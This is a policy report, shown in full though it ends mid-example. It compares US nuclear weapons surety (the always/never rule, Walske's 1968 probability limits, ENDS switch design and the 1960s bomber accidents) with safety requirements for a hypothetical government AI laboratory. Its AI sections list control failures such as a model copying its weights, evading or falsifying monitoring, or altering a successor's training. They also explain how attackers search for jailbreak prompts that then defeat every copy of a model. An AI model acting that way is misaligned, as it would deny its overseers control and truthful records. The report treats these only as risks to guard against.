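# Nuclear Weapons Surety and What Government AI Laboratories Could Borrow from It

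## What nuclear surety is and what a government AI laboratory would be

Nuclear surety is the work of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control while keeping them usable. In the United States, the armed forces and a small group of government-owned laboratories do this work. A warhead may have to sit in a bunker or on a missile for decades without incident and still work at once if the President gives the order.

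Several proposals would have the US government own or run the development of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The nuclear weapons laboratories are the obvious precedent for keeping a dangerous technology in government hands. Whether their surety practices would carry over depends on what surety is and what kind of AI laboratory would adopt them.

### Always and never

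The standard public account is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons. The department defines surety as a combination of safety, security and control, but acknowledges in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a press release about a documentary on weapon safety, a deputy director of the laboratory instead lists "safety, security and reliability", omitting control and adding reliability, which the department treats separately. The department's choice seems better, because reliability often conflicts with safety, security and control.

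All surety work follows from what insiders call the always/never rule. A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises its use, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Sandia says "never" must hold despite accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent. The two requirements can conflict. A weapon that could not detonate at all would satisfy "never" but be worthless, while one that detonated at the first electrical pulse might do well on "always" but would endanger its own crew.

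Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as its design and the military requirement intend. In the Department of Defense account, safety engineers focus on what the weapon will do when the parts it needs to work fail. They prefer passive protection, which doesn't depend on anyone stepping in. Safety also includes measures that limit the scatter of radioactive material if a weapon burns or breaks up. Designers trade safety features against performance, and the department acknowledges that not every type of warhead has every available feature.

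The distinction between normal and abnormal environments keeps the two halves of the rule compatible. Normal environments are the conditions a weapon is expected to encounter and survive in working order, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or the jolt when someone drops its container a couple of inches. Abnormal environments are credible accidents, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a fire aboard ship, or a bullet impact. A weapon must be both reliable and safe in normal environments but only safe in abnormal ones, and the department sets a numerical limit on the chance of accidental detonation for each. This gives designers a lot of freedom, because a warhead in a burning aircraft may be ruined as long as it does not produce a nuclear explosion.

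Security and use control deal with threats from people. Security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. The basic tenets of the department's standard are to deny access and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Use control is the set of design features and procedures that allow authorised use and block deliberate unauthorised use. If a thief tries to steal a warhead, guards and fences (security) should stop the thief from reaching it. If they fail, a coded lock inside the weapon (use control) should stop the thief from setting it off, and if the thief's truck crashes and catches fire, the weapon's safety features should prevent a detonation. The categories overlap, since the department's definition of safety also mentions unauthorised actions. Surety also covers components, information and personnel, and it applies from a weapon's earliest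 design work to its retirement.

Four parts of a warhead come up often in surety work. The pit is the core of nuclear material, which contains plutonium. The high explosive is an ordinary chemical explosive whose force starts the nuclear reaction in the pit. Detonators set off the high explosive, and the firing set supplies them with electrical energy. Much of detonation safety consists of keeping stray electricity away from the firing set and detonators, and ensuring that if a fire or bullet sets off the explosive anyway, the explosion is almost certainly only chemical.

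### Who does what in the weapons complex

The Departments of Defense and Energy share responsibility for U.S. nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2018). The Department of Defense develops and operates the missiles and aircraft and writes the military requirements for the warheads they carry. The Department of Energy develops, produces and maintains the warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body, coordinates the two departments.

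The armed forces have custody of a weapon for most of its life, which means they are responsible for securing it and for controlling its movement, its transfer and who has access to it. NNSA designs and builds the weapon, transports it to and from the military, and takes it apart at the end. The two departments share responsibility for surety, so the organisation that builds the weapon remains partly responsible for its safety long after handing it over.

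Three laboratories within NNSA design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts. NNSA makes Livermore responsible for the safety and reliability of the "nuclear explosives package", the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia, with sites in both states, designs most of the other parts, including the electrical and mechanical ones that control whether a signal reaches the detonators. Production plants and a test site make up the rest of the complex, which the Congressional Research Service counts as eight sites in seven states.

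These NNSA sites are government-owned and contractor-operated. *Sites Within the U.S. Nuclear*, an overview from the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, explains that the agency oversees each site and an independent contractor runs it. The government owns the facilities, sets the mission and pays the bills, while the contractor manages the site and employs the staff. At Sandia the contractor is a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell, so an engineer working on a warhead's locks there is formally employed by that subsidiary, while the NNSA official supervising the contract is a civil servant.

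The contractor running the laboratory can pay outside the civil service scales, which helps it recruit scarce specialists, and the government can replace the contractor without closing the laboratory. But people the government does not employ hold much of the detailed knowledge of how the weapons behave. A federal overseer without strong technical staff would have to take the contractor's word for a great deal.

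### What an AI laboratory makes

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training, not from code written line by line. In pretraining, the developer starts with a very large neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and runs a program that changes those numbers until the network predicts its training data well. In post-training, the developer makes the network useful with worked examples from experts and tasks that a program can score. The final numbers are called the model weights.

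A model's weights, also called parameters, are stored as a file. Arcee AI (2026), in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, gives the size of its Trinity Large model as 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, with as many instances at once as the computers allow. Some developers, including Arcee, publish their weights ("open-weight" models). Others keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet.

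Developers do not specify a model's behaviour directly, so they use evaluations to find out what it can do and what it tends to do. They keep some of the tests out of the training data so that the model cannot simply have learned the answers. Evaluation is the closest thing AI has to a weapons test, though the model will meet many situations that nobody tested.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before release or without any release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and it may need access to the developer's own systems to do so. Internal deployment matters a good deal for surety because a safety process that starts at release would miss it.

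### What governments run at the end of 2026

The US Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, also leads the Genesis Mission, the government's main effort to bring AI into its laboratories. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. It is mostly about using AI to do science, and it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, which connects all 17 of the department's national laboratories. The department's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the core of the effort as a platform linking supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

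The Genesis Mission's first-year portfolio contained 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 12 second-phase awards announced in October total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. In one project, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a simulated twin of a fusion device. In another, Fermilab is using AI to design microchips that can survive in space and under heavy radiation.

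Money for the Genesis Mission is tight. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in late November that Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and that both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work across three offices at roughly $467.8 million. For now, the department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the wider effort, but Gil told Wilkinson that funding still keeps the mission smaller than it should be. He has also disputed reports that the department is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

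Companies fill much of the gap. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is about five times the Senate's figure, though credits can presumably cost a company well below their face value. The models also depend on industry. The Department of Energy's *models team fact sheet* describes a plan for experts from all 17 laboratories to develop a shared library of models and agents by "building on industry's advancements in AI".

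Genesis-Science-1 is the closest thing in Genesis to a frontier model trained by a government laboratory, but a company, Arcee AI, trains it. The Department of Energy (2026) announced this open-weight model for scientific research in August as the first of a new class. Arcee also secures the computing power, curates the data and releases the model. The national laboratories supply scientific material, define representative tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. This gives them useful experience as customer and examiner, but Arcee will gain the hardest-won knowledge about how the model came to behave as it does. Arcee also presents the model as a tool for scientific computing and does not claim that it will match the strongest general models.

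In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already operate public AI laboratories, but they do not claim that any of the three trains frontier models. Despite its supercomputers, Genesis offers no public example of a government laboratory training such a model itself. A classified project in any country might leave no public trace, so the lack of public examples does not rule one out.

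Proposals for a government AI laboratory go back a couple of years. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level or better general AI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies steer AI policy off course. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the government should take them over and run them as national laboratories. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalising AI companies without waiting for them to fail.

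Part ownership currently has more political support. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a plan in June for a public fund to take half the stock of the largest AI firms, and Trump said days later that the government might take equity stakes, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Shares and board seats would give the public a vote and a dividend but, unlike a government laboratory, would leave the company's managers in charge of training runs, access to the weights and the decision to release.

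### The reference laboratory

An essay or a stock-transfer bill doesn't describe a laboratory in enough detail to test safety practices against it, so this report uses a hypothetical one, called the reference laboratory. The government owns the laboratory, including the buildings, computers and model weights, and a contractor operates it and employs the staff, as at Sandia. The laboratory trains one frontier model, runs many copies of it internally, and supplies it to other government agencies. An agency may use the model on the laboratory's servers or hold a copy of the weights on its own secure machines.

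Contractor operation makes the laboratory closely comparable to the weapons laboratories, and it is probably also the realistic choice. Schneier and Sanders want pay at their nationalised laboratories to match civil service pay, and accept that employees who dislike this can leave. Such departures would be a bigger problem for a laboratory that has to keep a frontier model safe, because it needs the people who understand the model.

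The reference laboratory would differ from Genesis by training its own models. A laboratory that buys its model can test it and restrict its use, but it cannot apply a design rule to a model that someone else has already designed. Surety in the weapons complex begins with the weapon's design, and only a laboratory that trains its own models could try the same approach. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, about thirty times what the Senate draft allows for Genesis. A company's loss is only a rough guide to the cost of a frontier programme, but it suggests that the reference laboratory would need a far larger appropriation than any Congress is now considering.

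The internal copies are there because an AI laboratory, unlike a weapons laboratory, uses its own product every day. Hundreds or thousands of copies might be writing the laboratory's software and running its experiments, with some access to the machines that hold the weights. Arcee AI has planned for a milder version of this problem with Genesis-Science-1. The model will work in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and won't have blanket access to the department's systems. The system will record its prompts, tool calls and code changes, and people will approve decisions that involve safety or security. Arcee adds that the institution responsible for the work still has to design and enforce such controls itself. At the reference laboratory, that institution would be the contractor, overseen by a federal agency.

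When the laboratory supplies a model to other agencies, it recreates the split between NNSA and the armed forces. The laboratory builds the model and knows it best, but a defence, intelligence or health agency uses it, under conditions the builders may not have foreseen. An agency that holds its own copy of the weights has something like custody, and someone has to decide what obligations it then has to the laboratory, starting with reporting what went wrong.

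## Setting the requirement and putting numbers on it

Designers can't trade safety against performance until someone specifies how much of each a weapon must have. For US nuclear weapons, these requirements are based on the always/never rule and expressed as a few numbers, some of them too small for any test to confirm.

### How safety and reliability pull apart

Almost anything that keeps a stray signal away from the detonators can also block the real one. For example, a switch designed to stay open until it receives the right signal might stick open once in 1,000 authorised uses and close by mistake once in 1,000 accidents (invented figures, to keep the sums easy). If two of these switches fail independently and are wired in series, so that current has to pass through both, they will both close by mistake in only one accident in a million. But the weapon will be a dud about once in 500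 uses, because either switch can stick. Wiring the switches in parallel reduces duds to one in a million uses, but lets a stray signal through in about one accident in 500.

The first designers worried mostly about duds. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts that Los Alamos at first wanted fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses because the country had fissile material for only a few bombs. Some parts came from household oven timers and bomber radars and failed often, so the designers duplicated them. In the early 1950s, with more material on the way, a joint military and civilian committee relaxed the goal to one failure in 100. The later safety limits are far stricter because nobody can undo an accidental detonation, whereas a commander can make up for a dud by using a second weapon.

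Safety engineers ask how parts fail rather than which parts must work, and they have to allow for fires and crashes that nobody can fully list. The Sandia engineer Donnell writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) that early designers guessed what would happen in an accident. They assumed, for instance, that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. But some short circuits could cause further faults and make the situation more dangerous.

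A safety feature can itself add danger. In 1967 Jack Howard, a Sandia manager who had recently returned from a senior Pentagon post, wrote to the physicist Edward Teller that pursuing safety carelessly might make a weapon less safe. His example was the wiring for a coded lock, which could carry a lightning strike into the warhead. In the letter, which Stevens reprints, Howard traced the basic difficulty to the demand for quick reaction. The forces wanted weapons that a crew could turn from "perfectly safe" to "perfectly reliable" with very little time and effort.

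### Where the numbers came from

The Department of Defense sets three numerical limits for all US nuclear weapons:

- In normal environments, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per credible accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. This is one-point safety.

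The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. The first limit is set per weapon lifetime, the second per accident, and the third per explosion that has already begun.

Before 1968, safety requirements often left out the unit. Stevens cites a typical requirement that capped the chance of premature detonation during storage, transport and handling at one in a million, but did not specify whether the limit was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske chaired the committee that linked the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories. He saw that if the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100, which no official could have defended in public.

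Sandia's engineers explained that they had meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and added a much stricter one for everyday storage and handling, one in a billion per weapon lifetime. Across 10,000 weapons, that gave a total of one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk". Officials worked backwards to the one in a billion from a national total they could accept, rather than measuring it. In his letter of 14 March 1968, Walske set both figures and allowed a looser limit of one in 10,000 for a warhead between launch and its final arming signal.

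A second letter, three weeks later, tightened the requirement for one-point safety. The estimated chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000 if the explosion started at one particular point in the explosive. Multiplying this by a one in 1,000 chance that an accident would set off the explosive at exactly that point brought the overall chance down to one in a million. The new wording requires a chance of no more than one in a million wherever the explosion starts. Stevens generally distrusts this sort of multiplication because the errors in each estimate tend to get lost.

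Donnell's slides for the same 2011 talk present the numerical requirements as a response to the bomber crashes at Palomares and Thule, which scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland. The timing fits the 1966 Palomares crash better than the Thule crash, which happened in January 1968, after Walske's discussions had begun. Stevens puts more weight on the ambiguous wording and the political trouble it could cause.

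The stockpile is smaller now, at roughly 3,700 warheads by public estimates. At one in a billion per warhead, the chance that any of them would ever detonate by itself in normal conditions is 3.7 in a million, or about one in 270,000. If each warhead serves for 30 years, that is about one in eight million per year. These are the risks the requirement permits, and the warheads' actual risks may differ.

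### What 32 accidents can prove

Donnell counts 32 accidents in more than 60 years of US nuclear weapons, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. This record supports only a weak claim about safety. If each accident has the same chance *p* of a nuclear detonation, the chance of no detonation in 32 accidents is (1 − *p*)³². That falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.09, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 9% per accident. Even if the chance were one in 50 per accident, 20,000 times the permitted level, 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation would be more likely than not.

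Even the 9% bound is optimistic, because it counts all 32 accidents as trials. Many early weapons kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule, and Donnell's slides describe them as inherently safe while the capsule was out. An accident to a weapon in that state could not have given a nuclear yield, so it is no evidence about the chance of one. The official definition of an accident also covers thefts, losses and public hazards that were only implied. If only 16 of the 32 put a weapon at real risk of a nuclear detonation, the bound rises to 17%. Crashes with several bombs aboard add some trials, but bombs in the same fire are hardly independent.

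Engineers learn more from failures of individual safeguards than from the absence of a catastrophe. The same slides report that 25 ready/safe switches, early safety devices in the firing lines, operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 through malfunction or human error. No detonation followed, but 25 events are enough to show that one of the barriers was weak.

Trials cannot come close to confirming the requirement. Even with no failures, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below *p* takes about 3/*p* independent trials. For one in a million, that means three million accidents, which would take more than five million years at the historical rate. The lifetime criterion would need three billion warhead lifetimes. Donnell adds that realistic destructive tests are prohibitively expensive, that there aren't adequate facilities for them, and that no number of them could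 cover every possible accident.

Engineers therefore have to rely on the design. They can try to show that two barriers each fail at most once in 1,000 accidents and that nothing makes them fail together, which gives a combined failure rate of at most one in a million. That result depends mostly on the second claim. If one accident in 10,000 defeats both barriers, the true failure rate is at least 100 times the calculated one.

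The people who did this work disagreed about whether to state results as numbers. Around 1970 Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to assign probabilities in their safety analyses. Stevens had lost patience with the tiny, "unsupportable" values that defence contractors were producing. In 1972, when the Army had to defend the safety of its Safeguard missile-defence system, Walske objected that its slide didn't use the standard one in a million, then asked whether anyone could support even the figure on the slide. After a silence, Stevens said the estimate might hold in normal conditions, but the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. The chairman of the Army's safety committee then said that the committee used only qualitative standards and did not recognise Walske's numbers.

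Walske ordered a closer study, and a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could trigger the launch circuits of one of the system's missiles. The analyst found this by working through the circuits and the data on how parts fail, and no probability target could have replaced that work. But the target had given Walske grounds to challenge the Army. It also turned out to be more demanding than its author expected. The 1968 letter said the new standards would not add to development time or cost, but by the 1972 meeting the Atomic Energy Commission had already stopped producing one weapon and recalled finished units because they fell short of the standards in abnormal environments.

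### An always/never rule for a model

The reference laboratory would need its own written rule before it could design to meet it. The table lists candidate rules and the unit in which the laboratory might count failures.

| | Requirement | Count failures per |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Copy the model's weights, or help anyone copy them, to a machine the laboratory has not approved | year of running each copy |
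| Never | Give real help towards a mass-casualty weapon to someone with no authority to ask | request on the subject |
| Never | Take a destructive action on a live system without an authorised order | action on a live system |
| Never | Switch off, evade or falsify monitoring | action |
| Never | Change a successor's training data or tests without approval | training run |
| Always | Stop when an authorised officer orders it | stop order |
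| Always | Carry out authorised emergency work, such as defending a government network | call for help |
| Always | Leave a true record of what it did | action |

The tension between "always" and "never" applies here too. A model that refused every question about dangerous pathogens would do well on the second line but would be useless to a health agency planning for an outbreak, much as a dud weapon is useless when it is needed. Two "always" duties can also conflict, for example if an officer orders the model to stop while it is halfway through defending a network.

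The wording is also less precise than Walske's, because "real help" is a matter of judgement, while four pounds of TNT clearly separates a nuclear detonation from something less. The laboratory would have to supply worked examples and name the people who decide doubtful cases, or its failure counts would mean little.

The laboratory must next choose an acceptable failure rate, and copying the rates used for nuclear weapons would be misleading. Suppose the laboratory runs 10,000 copies of its model and each takes 10,000 actions a day, about one every nine seconds. That makes 100 million actions a day. One failure per million actions, which sounds like a nuclear standard, would mean 100 failures a day. One per billion would mean a failure every ten days. To expect only one failure in a century, the laboratory would need a rate of about one in 3.7 trillion actions.

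Walske's method would be more useful to an AI laboratory than his numbers. The laboratory would take the total risk it could tolerate for each line of the table and divide it by the number of exposures to get a limit per exposure. It could also reduce the number of exposures, since a limit per accident does not restrict how many accidents happen. After Palomares and Thule, the Department of Defense ended its airborne alert flights so that fewer weapons would be at risk. A laboratory could similarly give fewer copies of its model access to live systems, which would lower the total risk even if the model behaved no better.

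The laboratory can run trials much more easily than the weapons designers can. At 100 million actions a day, it would complete three million in about 43 minutes and three billion in a month. It could therefore demonstrate a failure rate below one in a billion on routine work, provided its checks caught every failure and the trial work resembled later use. It would have to restart the count after retraining the model. Trials still could not practically demonstrate the one-in-a-century target, because they would take about three centuries.

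### Why attackers spoil the arithmetic

The trial arithmetic assumes that tests are drawn at random from the same population as real use, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose only one prompt in a billion would get the model to help with a weapon. Random testing would need about three billion clean trials to show that the rate was no higher, and very few users would type such a prompt by accident. But an attacker searches for one, learns from each refusal, and may use another AI system to do the searching. Once the attacker has a prompt that works, the chance that the model will fail on the next attempt is close to one.

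Copies of a model make this worse. Two warheads of the same type share a design, but they sit in different bunkers and are exposed to different accidents. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one will probably defeat them all, and an attacker can send it to every copy within minutes. Counting the copies as 10,000 independent safeguards would be a serious mistake.

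Weapons engineers faced a version of this problem and mostly declined to put numbers on it. Stevens explains that the risk of deliberate unauthorised use depends on the threat, so the programme handles it through threat scenarios, which "cannot meaningfully be defined probabilistically". In about 1969 Stevens set up a small group to determine an acceptable level of risk for plutonium scatter, including scatter from a device that would destroy a weapon if someone tampered with it. The group concluded that a goal strict enough to satisfy the public would constrain weapon design intolerably. Deliberate acts were especially troublesome, and the work stopped.

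The reference laboratory should probably make the same division, setting failure rates for accidental errors in ordinary work and scenarios for attacks. A scenario would specify the attacker, the attacker's access and computing power, and how long the model and its safeguards must hold out. "Ten specialists with full use of the public interface find no reliable way through in 1,000 hours" is a requirement that a laboratory can test and fail. Meeting it would not establish the probability of a successful attack, because another specialist might find a way through that the ten missed.

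### Company thresholds and the argument over numbers

Most of the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are qualitative. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risks and needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports such thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' frameworks it compares, all published by December 2025. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's comparable threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the ability to give novices "meaningful" help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021.

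Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. The exceptions are xAI and Magic, which rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's Senate Bill 53 sets a permitted rate of failure. The code calls for "measurable" risk tiers, and the California law makes large developers publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

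A capability threshold, even one expressed as a numerical benchmark score, differs from Walske's limits. It defines when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not how often those safeguards may fail. A nuclear programme with only this kind of rule would identify which bombs needed a safety switch but have no standard for how reliable the switch must be.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a safety claim means little until society has decided how much risk it will accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They object to companies claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a figure. They prefer the approach of the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths per million people per year, with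 a design target at least a thousand times lower. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide what is acceptable.

Walske's letter is an awkward precedent for the democratic part of this argument. Walske, a Pentagon official, set the limits after consulting four people at Sandia, in a letter that the government declassified only later. But he at least did not work for the organisation that had to meet the limits. There would be no such separation if the reference laboratory's contractor chose its own failure rates.

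Khlaaf and Myers West also insist that evaluators can assess the safety of a general-purpose system only for a stated use. Stating the use is hard for a company with a billion users, but easier for a laboratory whose customers are a few dozen agencies, each of which could describe what it wants the model to do.

Numerical requirements suit some of the laboratory's duties well. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce an industrial scale, the safety integrity level, that grades protective systems by how often they fail when called on. The top grade allows between one failure in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The laboratory could aim for that grade in an emergency stop for the model. If it drilled the stop 100 times a day with no failures, it could demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000 or lower after 300 days, at least for stops that nobody is trying to defeat.

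Weapons engineers' biggest worry about numbers is that they can create false confidence. Stevens says that during the Apollo programme NASA estimated that about one launch in 1,000 would end in an abort. A Sandia engineer thought one in ten was more realistic, and NASA apparently accepted the point, since it protected the plutonium power sources aboard against an unplanned return to Earth. Apollo 13 later had to abort. NASA's figure may have been wrong by a factor of 100, but an outsider could dispute it more easily than an assurance that aborts were "very unlikely".

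A target can also lead designers to stop improving safety once they meet it. According to Stevens, one working principle of the weapons programme is that a design earns no reward for being safer than the agreed threshold, so designs that reach it compete on cost, size and weight. This makes sense if engineers know that a design has reached the threshold. If nobody can calculate an AI model's failure rate under attack, the same principle would let the contractor stop work based on a guess that the model had reached it.

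On balance, the reference laboratory should have numerical limits for accidental failures. Without them, nobody would notice that a failure rate of one in a million actions means 100 failures a day at the laboratory's volume. The federal agency that oversees the contractor should set the tolerable total for each "never" event and publish it with the expected number of actions. The contractor would then divide that total among its systems and revise the division whenever it ran more copies of them.

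## Designing safety that does not depend on people or luck

Trials could not confirm the safety limits, so US weapons engineers had to rely on design. They learned how to do this from aircraft accidents in the 1960s and from laboratory tests that contradicted much of what they had assumed.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed-pit weapons, which hold their nuclear material permanently, so crews could no longer keep a bomb safe by leaving that material out and had to rely on switches instead. *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver, 2014) describes the two main kinds. A ready/safe switch had a small motor powered by a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, meant to arrive only when the crew armed the bomb. An environmental sensing device blocked the circuit until it detected the acceleration or air pressure of a weapon on its way to a target. But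 a short circuit could also supply 28 volts, and a sensor could not distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental one.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One fell freely and broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down under its parachute, much as it would have in an attack, and had little damage.

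People still disagree about how close the second bomb came to a nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense's short account, which Donnell reproduces, describes the damage and adds only that no explosion occurred. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, was much more alarmed in a 1969 memo that stayed secret until 2013. He found that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms he counted on the bomb, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", a ready/safe switch in its safe position. But *What is Surety*, a 1999 brochure from Sandia National Laboratories, concludes that in the bomber crashes of the period, "early safety designs worked as intended".

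Both views fit the facts, since one switch worked as intended and it was the only one left. Jones has the better argument, because that switch was not dependable. The memo lists several cases in which bombers had flown with it enabled because of shorted wires or human error, and an aircraft breaking up in mid-air could easily short wires. Still, "one switch away" does not establish how likely a detonation was. The switch might have held in 99 such accidents out of 100 or in only half of them, and nobody had the data to tell.

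Accidents could also spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In December 1964 a B-58 slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. Parts of all five burned, though the contamination stayed close to the aircraft. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear yield, but the explosions spread radioactive material, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Searchers did not recover a third bomb from the sea until April.

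Two years later another B-52 crashed about seven miles from the runway at Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The clean-up removed some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Air Force cancelled the airborne alert programme the day after the crash.

Donnell draws two lessons from these years. An accident can produce conditions like those of a real attack, as the fall at Goldsboro did. It can also combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, so designers should assume these hazards will occur together or in the worst possible order.

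### The burned board room

Earlier designers had relied on the assumption that current could not cross between circuits on opposite sides of a warhead or on different tracks of a circuit board. Sandia formed a nuclear weapon safety department, which Stevens dates to 1968 and 1969, and its engineers began to burn, crush and electrify components to test that assumption.

Weaver reports that wires from opposite sides of a damaged warhead could end up touching. Circuit boards melted and made connections that were not in the design, and an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. Insulation is also unreliable in a fire, because many plastics and resins char and leave behind carbon that can conduct electricity. According to Donnell, electricity already present in the weapon system could pass through such damage to the circuits that charge the weapon for firing. The department collected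 the wrecked parts in its "burned board room" and showed them to Sandia's managers and to visitors from the Pentagon.

The engineers decided to count a part towards safety only if it was designed specifically to survive an accident or to fail in a known way during one. They therefore did not need to catalogue every way a circuit board might burn. Most of the weapon could behave unpredictably, provided that a small protected region did not. Within two years they had a plan along these lines, which became enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS).

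### Four principles

The Department of Defense handbook explains ENDS through isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

**Isolation.** Designers put the parts that a detonation needs, such as the firing set, in an exclusion region, a space enclosed by a barrier that blocks significant electrical energy, including lightning. Weaver describes the barriers as complete Faraday cages, meaning conducting shells that carry electricity around their contents. No barrier is perfect, so designers also choose parts that need an unusual form of energy to work, according to Donnell. The small current that leaks through is then the wrong kind to operate them.

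A completely sealed region would make the weapon a dud, so the barrier needs gateways, called stronglinks. A stronglink is a mechanical switch built to withstand shock, heat and high voltage. It can sit between the outside world and the firing set, or between the firing set and the detonators. Under modern requirements, each firing set must have two independent stronglinks.

**Incompatibility.** Each stronglink lets current through only after it receives its own unique signal, a pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The first stronglink checks for human intent. Its pattern must not be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The second checks the weapon's trajectory. Its pattern is often stored in a sensing system, which sends it only if the weapon has followed the expected path. A ballistic missile warhead, for example, has to leave the atmosphere and come back. At Goldsboro,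 the falling bomb might have satisfied a trajectory stronglink, but it could not have supplied the intent signal.

If an accident produced long and short pulses at random, the chance of matching a 20-pulse pattern would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. But real accidents tend to produce steady voltages and regular repeating pulses rather than random ones, so engineers analyse each pattern to make sure it doesn't resemble anything in nature. The stronglink also locks in its safe state after a wrong pattern, because a switch that allowed unlimited attempts would eventually receive the right one by chance.

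**Inoperability.** Any barrier will fail if the fire is hot enough. Designers therefore include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower level of heat or damage than the stronglinks and the barrier. It often contains a material with a known melting point. Donnell defines assured safety as keeping energy away from the critical parts until the weapon has become irreversibly unable to work. The designer has to ensure this order but doesn't have to predict the accident.

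**Independence.** The two stronglinks have different patterns, so a flaw that defeats one should leave the other working. Donnell gives a minimum of three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. Designers also try to limit the number of safety-critical parts. They mark each one on the drawings and control changes to it more strictly than changes to the rest of the weapon.

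### One bomb in an aircraft fire

Suppose a bomber carrying one ENDS bomb crashes on take-off and its fuel ignites. Nobody has entered the intent signal. Suppose also that the weaklink fails at 250°C and the stronglinks and barrier fail at 600°C (invented figures).

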